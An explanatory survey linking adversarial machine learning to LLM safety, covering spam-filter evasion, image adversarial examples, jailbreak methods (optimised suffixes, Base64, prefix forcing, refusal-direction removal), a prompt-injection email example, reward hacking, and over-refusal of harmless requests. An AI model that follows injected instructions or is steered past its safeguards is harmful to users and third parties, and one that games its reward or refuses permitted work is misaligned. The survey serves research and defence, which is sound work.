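# What the adversarial machine learning security tradition taught and missed about LLM alignment

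## What were adversarial machine learning and alignment before they met?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems and defences against them. A learning system is a program that derives its rules from examples, such as a spam filter trained on thousands of labelled messages or a network that names the object in a photograph. The field began in 2004 with researchers who wanted to know how spammers beat spam filters. It remained a small specialty of computer security for about ten years, then grew very fast once researchers found that image classifiers could be beaten too. From 2023 it supplied many of the methods and researchers for work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

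AI alignment is a separate field whose researchers try to make a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Most of its early problems involve no attacker. The two fields met over the practical problem of how to stop a chatbot from helping with something its developer has forbidden when a user is determined to get that help.

### The arithmetic of a spam filter

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data a system is used on will resemble its training data. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that spam breaks this assumption because the messages change in response to the filter, as spammers find out what gets through and write more of it. Methods for data that drifts over time do not solve this, since they don't allow for drift that depends on the classifier.

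The spam filters of the time were simple enough that a spammer could work out an attack by hand. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight, which is the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3.0, and "free" is eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail (weight +2.1), "winner" six times (+1.8) and "click" three times (+1.1). A message with those words scores 5.0, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds "meeting", which is four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam (−1.4), and "attached", which is two and a half times as common (−0.9). The score drops to 2.7, and the filter lets the message through with its advertisement unchanged. These figures are invented, but real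 filters of this type do the same calculation.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, their standard filter missed 94 of the unaltered spams. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, it still missed 408.

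They fixed this by adding a model of the spammer to the filter. For each incoming message, the improved filter also estimates how likely it is that a spammer, disguising some spam with as little effort as possible, would have produced exactly that message. Against the word-adding attack, it recovered fully, missing 93 spams and blocking no legitimate mail. But this depended on the spammer making the move they expected. When the group let the spammer and the filter respond to each other over many rounds, they never reached a stable state. The harmless words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after a while they counted as harmless again.

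The game also assumed that each side knew everything relevant about the other. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and studied how an attacker might manage without it. Their experiments in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, from the same year, used filters trained on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. An attacker with no access to the filter has to guess which added words will make spam look legitimate. Random dictionary words backfire because so much spam already contains them. Words that are common in news stories or online discussion but rare in spam work much better. Adding 150 or fewer words from a well-chosen list got half of the blocked spam past either of the two filters tested.

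When attackers could send test messages, the number fell to 30. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, then changes words one at a time until two messages differ by a single word and only one is blocked. The blocked message is now barely over the threshold, so the attacker can test a candidate word by adding it and seeing whether the message gets through. This takes many yes-or-no answers from the filter but no access to its weights. Attackers on later systems used the same idea. In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining made the attacks on the filter less effective, which suggests a defence based mostly on keeping the filter up to date.

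### Goal, knowledge, capability

The spam papers studied particular tricks, whereas Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) wanted to classify all possible attacks. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* uses a network intrusion detector as its running example and sorts attacks by three properties. The first, influence, is whether the attacker can alter the training data or can only probe the finished system. The second, specificity, is whether the attacker needs one particular input to pass or will accept any. The third is the security violation that results. An *integrity* violation lets something harmful through. An *availability* violation causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, for instance because it blocks legitimate traffic until an administrator switches it off.

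In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper with several of the same authors, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added a third violation, *privacy*, which they noted the original scheme had missed. In a privacy violation, an attacker uses a system's answers to learn confidential information about its training data or users.

What Barreno's group called causative and exploratory attacks, later writers mostly call poisoning and evasion. A poisoning attack changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. An evasion attack leaves the model alone and changes an input at the time of use so that the model errs. Crossed with the violations, the split gives a table that spam can nearly fill:

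| Violation | Attack at the time of use | Attack on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A spammer adds harmless words, and the spam arrives | A spammer sends innocent mail that shares the words of a planned spam, and the retrained filter lets the spam in |
| Availability | An attacker floods a chosen inbox | An attacker sends spam full of everyday words, and the retrained filter starts to block normal mail |
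| Privacy | An attacker queries the filter to copy it or to infer what it learned from | No standard example in the early taxonomies |

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a poisoning attack on integrity. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish the two. If it retrains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it learns to accept the spam as well.

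The same paper defined a threat model as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities." The version that became standard has three parts, and it is useful to keep them separate.

The attacker's *goal* is the violation they are after, together with how choosy they are about it.

An attacker's *knowledge* ranges from white-box access, where they know everything about a model including its internal numbers, to black-box access, where they can only send it queries. An attacker in between knows what kind of model it is and can collect similar data, but has never seen the trained model. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by two of its members, Biggio and Roli (2017) warned against taking "black-box" too literally, because anyone who attacks an animal classifier at least knows that it learned from pictures of animals.

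*Capability* covers what the attacker can change and by how much. Malware must still work after its author disguises it, and a spam message must still advertise something to be useful to the spammer. These limits belong in the threat model because they often determine whether an attack is practical.

Two habits came with the framework. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues preferred to overestimate the attacker, as computer security researchers commonly do. Huang and colleagues described the contest as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker then picks an attack, possibly knowing that choice. A defence does badly in this game if it works only against attackers who haven't studied it.

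### Two discoveries in 2013

By 2010 it was well known among these researchers that linear filters, which add up weights, were easy to evade. Many hoped that nonlinear filters, where the effect of one feature depends on the others, would resist evasion. In a 2013 example that Biggio and Roli recount, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it as aggressively as they could, but succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files. They admitted that they could not rigorously explain the detector's robustness. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for this one, so its failure revealed little about whether a better attack would work.

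The better attack appeared the same year, with Šrndić and Laskov among its authors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, treated evasion as an optimisation problem. Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score for a file $x$, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate, and let $x^0$ be the malicious file the attacker starts from. The attacker looks for

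$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

The attacker searches all the files within a permitted distance of the original for the one that the classifier rates as most innocent. If the classifier's score is smooth, the attacker can use its gradient to find the direction in which the score falls fastest, then take small steps that way. The classifier does not have to be linear.

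The PDF experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, with counts of certain keywords as features. Removing content from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who had never seen the trained detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled, then attacking the substitute.

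Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because the attack relied on the gradient, and the network's score was almost flat far from the decision boundary. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the altered file towards typical legitimate files, the attack worked on neural networks too. Flat gradients later made some of the failed defences for image classifiers look secure as well.

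In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google, Facebook and two universities arrived at a very similar procedure while trying to understand what image networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but they found changes that people could hardly see. In one set of pictures that the network had classified correctly, such changes made it label every picture "ostrich". They called these altered inputs adversarial examples, a name still in use.

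Random noise is much less effective than changes computed for a particular network. In tests on handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers correct, while computed changes about one sixteenth as large left none correct. The altered digits also fooled other networks to some extent, including ones trained on entirely different examples. For two networks of the same design trained on separate halves of the data, digits altered to defeat one caused errors on the other in 5.9% of cases, rising to 43% with larger changes. Random noise of that larger size caused errors in 2.7% of cases. If attacks carry over between models at all, keeping a model secret protects it less than one would hope.

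Biggio and Roli were annoyed that paper after paper dated the field to 2014, when the image results became widely known. In their view, deep learning researchers then rediscovered what security researchers already knew, including attacks through substitute models and attacks by repeated gradient steps. Biggio and Roli had a stake in this complaint, since much of the overlooked work was Biggio's own. They are plainly right about the dates, and none of the thirteen works that Szegedy and colleagues cited was a security paper about attacking learning systems. Their case is more mixed on substance, because nobody in the spam literature had shown that an alteration too small to see would change the output of a state-of-the-art image network, and it was this result that attracted wide attention.

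The two starting points also led to a lasting difference in what people measured. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change to an input that flips the model's answer, which suits a study of how unstable a network is. Biggio and Roli thought this was the wrong quantity for security, because an attacker who can make a larger change will do so, and will aim for an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence. They wanted researchers to report how performance falls as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes.

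### The general form, and the small-perturbation limit

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for why invisible changes to an image can matter so much. Consider a classifier that adds up weighted pixels, much as a spam filter adds up weighted words. Suppose it has 10,000 pixels with weights of average size 0.1, and an attacker can shift each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction hurts the classifier. Each shift changes the score by only about 0.001, but together they change it by 10. A spammer needed a few words with large weights, whereas an image attacker can make tiny changes to thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks, despite their many layers, behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. Their attack computes one gradient and moves every pixel one small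 step in the harmful direction. In their best-known demonstration, the step was the size of the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole subject into one formula. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers $\theta$ to make its *loss*, a measure of how wrong its answers are, as small as possible. The attacker takes an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ and does the reverse:

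$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The defender chooses $\theta$ to keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, this is done by training the model on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no attacker could fool the model with a change in $S$. This guarantee would be much stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it would cover only the changes in $S$.

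For images, researchers usually chose $S$ to be a small *$L_p$ ball*, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original, where $p$ determines how distance is measured. With $p$ = infinity, distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount. With $p$ = 2, it is ordinary straight-line distance. With $p$ = 1, it is the total size of all the changes, which in the PDF experiment was the number of keywords added.

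If an attacker can only make changes too small to see, the correct label stays the same and nobody has to check the altered picture. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with one of an ostrich, and the classifier would be right to answer "ostrich". Mądry and colleagues presented their limit as an approximation of what looks the same to a person and called for better ones. Critics later doubted that real attackers respect any such limit, and it fits text poorly.

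### Alignment and the wrong objective

In the adversarial machine learning work described so far, the designers know what the system should do, such as block spam or recognize a dog, and an attacker makes it fail. Alignment researchers began with systems that fail without an attacker, because the objective the designers specified was not quite what they wanted.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called such failures accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design." It listed five research problems. Two come from having the wrong objective. A system may cause damage that its objective does not mention (side effects), or it may find a way to score well without doing the job (reward hacking). For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt could earn the reward by covering the camera. A third problem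 arises when the right objective is impractical to check often, as when only a human expert can judge the work. The remaining two concern what a system does while it is still learning and how it behaves when conditions differ from those in training.

That last problem, which they called distributional shift, resembles the one Dalvi's group had started with. In both, a system receives data unlike its training data. In distributional shift the world has simply changed, whereas spammers deliberately choose changes that the filter handles badly.

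In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most reward hacking on record is harmless and fixable, but their argument concerns more capable systems. They consider a system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes, where the objective is slightly wrong because human preferences are too complex to write down. They prove that under certain conditions such a system brings about catastrophe if it is sufficiently capable, while simple or even random behaviour would be safe. The danger comes from the system's competence, whereas a spam filter's errors are failures of skill, so a better filter is a safer one. How worrying the result is depends on whether real systems meet the conditions, and in particular on whether they pursue fixed objectives of that sort.

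People may recognise what they want even when they cannot write it down. Training from human feedback relies on this, and it became the usual way to turn a language model into an assistant. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be useful. Developers then have people compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and they adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The reward model stands in for human judges, who are too slow and expensive to consult millions of times. Because it only approximates their judgment, the worry about the wrong objective returns, since a language model can learn to produce answers that score higher than they should.

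Refusal training uses the same methods for a narrower purpose. Developers collect requests they consider harmful, such as requests for help making a weapon, and train the model to decline them by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding it for refusing. The model generally keeps the knowledge it would need to answer, but it learns to distinguish these requests from others and refuse them. A developer who set out to align an assistant has therefore also built something much like a filter.

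People soon began to treat it as one. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, meaning its refusal training and any other measures around the model to prevent misuse. The attacker is the user, and the opponent is the developer, whose rules the user wants to get around. Any harm from the answer usually falls on a third party. In the older vocabulary of adversarial machine learning, a jailbreak is an evasion attack, because the user changes the input and not the model.

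In *prompt injection*, by contrast, the user is the victim, and the attacker is an outsider who places instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's private files to a stranger. The attack works if the model treats that text as a command instead of as something to summarise. Refusal training gives little protection, because forwarding a file is an ordinary request when it comes from the user.

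## How did attacks on classifiers become attacks on refusal?

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to screen requests, much as a spam filter screens email, but attacks on filters did not work directly on chatbots at first. An attacker can evade a filter by lowering the score it gives a message. Because a chatbot produces text, and a harmful answer can take many forms, it was unclear what number an attacker should try to change. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers settled on the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to the request.

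### Trigger words

Image attacks change pixels by tiny amounts. Text comes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, with nothing halfway between two tokens. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found a way to use gradients despite this in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They borrowed the universal perturbation from image research, where it is a single pattern that makes a classifier err when an attacker adds it to almost any picture. Their equivalent was a short string of tokens an attacker could attach to any text.

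The search works because a language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding $e$. Let $L$ be the loss for the output the attacker wants, so that a lower $L$ means the model is closer to producing it. For each token in the trigger, the search looks through the model's vocabulary for the replacement $e'$ that minimises

$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e L,$$

an estimate of how the loss would change if $e'$ took the place of $e$. Gradients describe small steps, and swapping one word for another is a large one, so the estimate is rough. The search therefore keeps several promising replacements, runs the model on them and retains the best.

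One of the tasks was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. On pairs where it does, putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of another model, whose gradients the search never used, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. The attack worked partly because the models had learned from flawed training data to treat certain words as signs of a contradiction. Putting three odd words in front of positive film reviews lowered a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

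Wallace and colleagues could adapt their attack to a new task by changing only the loss, so they were able to use it on GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator at the time, as well as on classifiers. They wrote thirty racist sentences and searched for a trigger that made GPT-2 likely to produce similar text. The trigger worked even in front of harmless text, and it also worked on a version of GPT-2 three times as large. But GPT-2 had no refusal training for the attack to overcome.

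Most of these triggers were gibberish that ordinary users would never type. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind looked for failures that users might really meet. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. They still automated the search for inputs that make a model fail, but instead of using gradients, they had one language model write questions for another and a classifier mark the offensive replies. Half a million questions to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) drew 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Training the questioning model with a reward for each offensive reply raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because the training had led it to repeat one successful question about what the chatbot would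 do if it were invisible.

Anthropic did similar work with human attackers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 of their attacks and reported that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds of model it tested did not. This suggested that training on human feedback helped against human attackers, but left open how well it would work against a gradient search.

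### Aiming at the first phrase

Three groups took this up within a few months of each other in 2023, and several of their members came from adversarial machine learning. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote two of the three papers, had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote one, had worked on provable defences for such classifiers.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked whether a model that is usually harmless stays harmless on the worst input an attacker can construct. Checking a whole answer for harm at every step of the search would have been too slow, so they looked for an input that made the model begin with a chosen harmful phrase. They found that once a model had begun that way, it continued without further help from the attacker.

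This mostly failed with text. They let two existing search methods choose 30 tokens of a user's message to Vicuna, an open chatbot (one whose parameters anyone can download). Even with the tokens in the better of two positions, the methods succeeded 8% and 1% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the methods were weak, they tested the methods on GPT-2, using cases where brute force had already found an input that produced the target output. The better method solved 11% of these cases, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The failures on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence of safety, just as Šrndić and Laskov's failed attack had been for their PDF detector.

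The old methods worked immediately on chatbots that also accept pictures. An image-classifier attack made all four versions tested produce the chosen phrase every time. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would do the same to models that read only text. Their test for success was easy to pass because it only checked whether a toxic word appeared. In one case, Vicuna generated profanity directed at the user, followed by an explanation that it was a joke.

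Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, altered a picture to make a chatbot, MiniGPT-4, more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then showed it the picture together with requests on other subjects. When no pixel could change by more than 16 of its 255 levels, the chatbot complied with 80% of requests about violence and crime, up from 50% with an ordinary picture. Without that limit, compliance with requests for disinformation rose from 49% to 91%. The picture made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests in general, whereas an adversarial example for a classifier produces one wrong label.

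The model complied with half of the requests about violence even when given an ordinary picture, so its safeguards were already weak, which is a reason to interpret the results cautiously. A text version of the attack took about twelve times as much computation and was less effective, and it lowered compliance on violence and crime to 24%.

The better text search came in July 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the user's request as it was and searched for a suffix $s$, a string of tokens to put after it, by solving

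$$\min_{s} \; -\log p(\text{agreeing phrase} \mid \text{request} + s).$$

The agreeing phrase was something like "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The restatement mattered because a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely.

The suffix attack on refusal is close to the evasion problem that Biggio's group had solved for PDF files in 2013. The model's first words correspond to the classifier's decision, either refusal or agreement, and the attacker follows the gradient towards agreement. The attacker no longer has to stay close to the original input and is limited only by the length of the suffix, which was 20 tokens in the tests.

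The method was a slightly modified version of an earlier one called AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt tries replacements at one chosen position in the suffix, whereas the new method tries them at every position before choosing. Zou's group searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 harmful requests. The new method succeeded on 88% of them against Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 36% for AutoPrompt. It also succeeded on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. The stronger text attacks that Carlini's group had predicted arrived within about a month.

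### From open models to closed ones

The search needs gradients, and therefore an open model. Commercial models are closed and allow only black-box access. Zou and colleagues searched on two or four open models together and tried the resulting suffixes on commercial ones. They used 388 requests:

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
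| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as a success if at least one of the suffixes worked. This is a fair measure of what a patient attacker could do, but it overstates how well any single suffix worked. Asking the model to start with "Sure, here's" worked 13.1% of the time on GPT-4 and never on either version of Claude.

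Attacks transfer because separate models trained on similar text are likely to learn similar associations, including some that predict the right answer in ordinary text but that an attacker can exploit. A suffix found on one model works on another if it relies on a shared association rather than a quirk of the first model. Searching on several models at once favours suffixes that rely on shared associations. Running the search for too long has the opposite effect. In Zou's tests, success on the closed models rose early in the search and then fell, although the suffix kept improving on the open models.

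Vicuna's training may explain much of the table. Vicuna learned from conversations with ChatGPT, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5, the model on which the suffixes worked best. Research on images had already shown that attacks transfer well from a copy to its original. Zou's group proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether the attacks improved. They reported that suffixes found on models trained on Claude's answers transferred best, but this was an average over several closed models, so it does not show whether the attacks improved on Claude itself.

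Qi's pictures transferred less well. The most effective picture made on another model raised the share of toxic replies from LLaVA, a chatbot built on Llama-2, from 9% to 21%, while a picture made on LLaVA itself raised it to 52%. By 2024, other researchers were citing work by Meade and colleagues that cast doubt on how reliably text suffixes transfer to closed models. The 2023 experiment showed that secrecy alone could not protect a commercial model, but its success rates come from a few models that happened to be closely related.

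### An explanation from training

The attack papers showed that refusal could fail but did little to explain why training had left it so fragile. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) looked for an explanation in how developers make chatbots and proposed two causes, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

A chatbot is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these *competing objectives* can conflict. Suppose a user makes a forbidden request and also asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase. Training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions like the second one, so it writes the phrase. A refusal would be very unlikely after such an opening in the text the model learned from, so the model goes on to answer the forbidden request. The suffix search exploits the same tendency, but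 uses computation to find text that triggers it.

The effect depends on the opening. In tests on 32 harmful requests, this kind of attack worked on GPT-4 22% of the time, but only 6% when the opening was just "Hello!" Telling the model to avoid the usual language of refusal worked 25% of the time, while the opposite instruction never worked.

*Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text and its refusals from a much smaller one, so it has skills that refusal training never covered. One such skill is reading and writing Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters and digits that people cannot read. GPT-4 had learned Base64, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests when both request and answer were encoded this way. The less capable GPT-3.5 was harder to attack with this method. It answered 3%, mostly because it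 could not follow the encoded text.

Combining the simple attacks worked better than any of them alone. The best combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Claude v1.3 had apparently received training against role-play attacks and resisted all of them, but this training did not protect it from the other attacks.

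Wei and colleagues pointed out that jailbreaks differ from most earlier adversarial examples. An altered photograph makes a classifier misidentify what is in the picture, but a model that decodes a Base64 request and answers it well has understood the request, and the attacker wants it to be as competent as possible. They concluded that larger models alone would not prevent jailbreaks, and that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. For instance, a filter that can't read Base64 can't judge a conversation written in it.

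Wei et al. had only indirect evidence for their two causes, because they could not inspect GPT-4's or Claude's training data. Later work has built on their account without settling the question. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood and treated Wei's account as the leading hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found support for mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model could resist one at a time, which agrees with Wei's own results on combined attacks.

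### What refusal looks like inside a model

With open models, researchers can look for the decision itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the internal state $h(x)$ of a model, a long list of numbers, as it was about to answer a request $x$. They did this for 128 harmful requests $H$ and 128 harmless ones $B$, then subtracted one average from the other:

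$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

The result is a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. Removing the part of every state that lay along this direction stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction to the states for harmless requests made the model refuse those too. One model declined to answer a question about the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers found such a direction in all 13 open models they examined, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Permanently removing it hardly affected scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and cost less than five dollars in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters.

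They also examined how an adversarial suffix works, using one suffix on one small model. A harmful request normally produced a strong signal along the refusal direction, even when random tokens followed it. With the adversarial suffix, the signal fell to about the level of a harmless request, and the parts of the model that contributed most to it shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. To this extent the classifier analogy is literally true, since the attack moves an internal score from the harmful side to the harmless side. But a single case is weak evidence about attacks in general.

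In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to the start of the answer instead. They compared chatbots with their versions from before safety training and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but this fell to 2% when it was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

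Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They proposed that this happens because training never covers the situation. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written otherwise. This explains why Zou's suffixes only had to elicit the first phrase of a harmful answer.

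Work since then has revised both findings:

- **The single direction.** Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), found whole regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five independent dimensions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Many of the directions differed considerably. Removing the one for safety left 30% to 50% of the refusals in some of the categories unrelated to safety.
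- **The first few tokens.** *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a training method that works in stages, and found that it suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, including well into the answer. Shallow refusal is thus a result of particular training methods, and developers can change it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. They show up clearly only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

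Arditi's method is still in use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, applies it to two newer models. Most of this recent work used open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Arditi's group warned that their result might not hold for the largest commercial models, and outsiders cannot check because they lack access to those models' internals.

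### Needless refusals

Treating refusal as a classifier's decision helps most with a problem users notice daily, the refusal of harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. These refusals are the classifier's false alarms. It can also miss a harmful request, which is what a jailbreak causes. Making the classifier stricter reduces misses but increases false alarms, as Perez and colleagues noted in 2022 about the classifier that marked their chatbot's replies.

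Joad and colleagues measured the trade-off in refusal. They chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests so that the unaltered model handled exactly half of each kind correctly, and then strengthened each of the eleven refusal directions in turn. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, in nearly the same way whichever direction they used. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information. Because they selected the requests for difficulty, the refusal rates don't measure how often people meet needless refusals in ordinary use.

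Training against one attack can have the same side effect. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in Wei's tests, but it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. It had apparently learned to reject the format itself as well as harmful content.

Even a low rate of false refusals matters, because most requests are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would refuse 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. The example shows why a developer can't answer each new jailbreak just by making the model more cautious. Strengthening the refusal direction in a trained model only moves the threshold for refusing, like adjusting the cutoff on a spam filter, but better training can reduce both kinds of error by teaching the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more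 accurately.

### What lies behind a refusal

A spam filter has no purpose beyond its decisions, so its owner can learn nearly everything about it by counting its errors. With a chatbot, alignment researchers also want to know whether it has a stable aim, such as avoiding harm to people, that would guide it even when nobody asks for anything forbidden. Zou and colleagues set this question aside, explaining in a footnote that they used "alignment" in the narrow sense of ensuring that models do not generate harmful content, though they thought their results would probably apply to other alignment goals too.

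Part of the answer, from work on models' internal states, is that recognising harm and refusing are separate. According to *Minionese* (2026), a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge in some layers of the models it studied, and suggests that certain jailbreaks exploit this divergence. If so, the older idea of an adversarial example as a disguise doesn't fit these attacks. The spammer's added words made the filter rate the message as innocent, whereas a jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful and answer it anyway.

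That weakens the case that a model refuses because it recognises harm. It doesn't prove that the model has no aim of preventing harm, since a person can also know that something is wrong and be talked into it. But an internal signal for harm doesn't amount to such an aim, because a model could represent harm accurately, as it represents grammar or geography, without acting on it. Refusal rates can't settle the question either. Qi's untrained model gave harmful answers only 2% of the time when an apology was inserted at the start of its replies, though it presumably had no aim of preventing harm.

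## Did the rule of testing against an adaptive attacker carry over?

A refusal rate also depends on the attacker. A chatbot may decline every request on a published list of jailbreaks and still comply with a new one written by someone who has studied its safeguards. Researchers who attack image classifiers met this problem in the 2010s and settled on the rule that a defence counts as robust only after it survives an *adaptive attack*, which is designed to beat that specific defence. Researchers who moved from images to language models kept the rule, but most people who proposed defences for language models did not apply it. By 2025 the results looked much like the image results of 2017.

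### Why the attacker moves last

Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle, which now bears his name, in an 1883 essay on military cryptography. Cryptographers keep only the key secret because a method that many people use will leak sooner or later and takes years to replace, while a key's owner can change it in a minute.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They let a defender keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A defence can draw fresh random numbers for every input, because an attacker who knows how it draws them still doesn't know the next draw. Adding the same secret numbers to every output fails the test, because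 an attacker can recover them by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

The game that Huang and colleagues described, in which the defender moves first, leads to the same rule. Write $s(d, a)$ for the share of attempts on which attack $a$ succeeds against defence $d$. Once $d$ is fixed, the attacker picks the best attack from $A$, the set that the threat model allows. The number that matters is therefore the one on the left:

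$$\max_{a \in A} \; s(d, a) \;\ge\; s(d, a_0).$$

Here $a_0$ is whatever attack the defender tested. Its success rate can only understate the risk. The gap is likely to be large when $a_0$ is an old attack, because the defender built $d$ to stop it.

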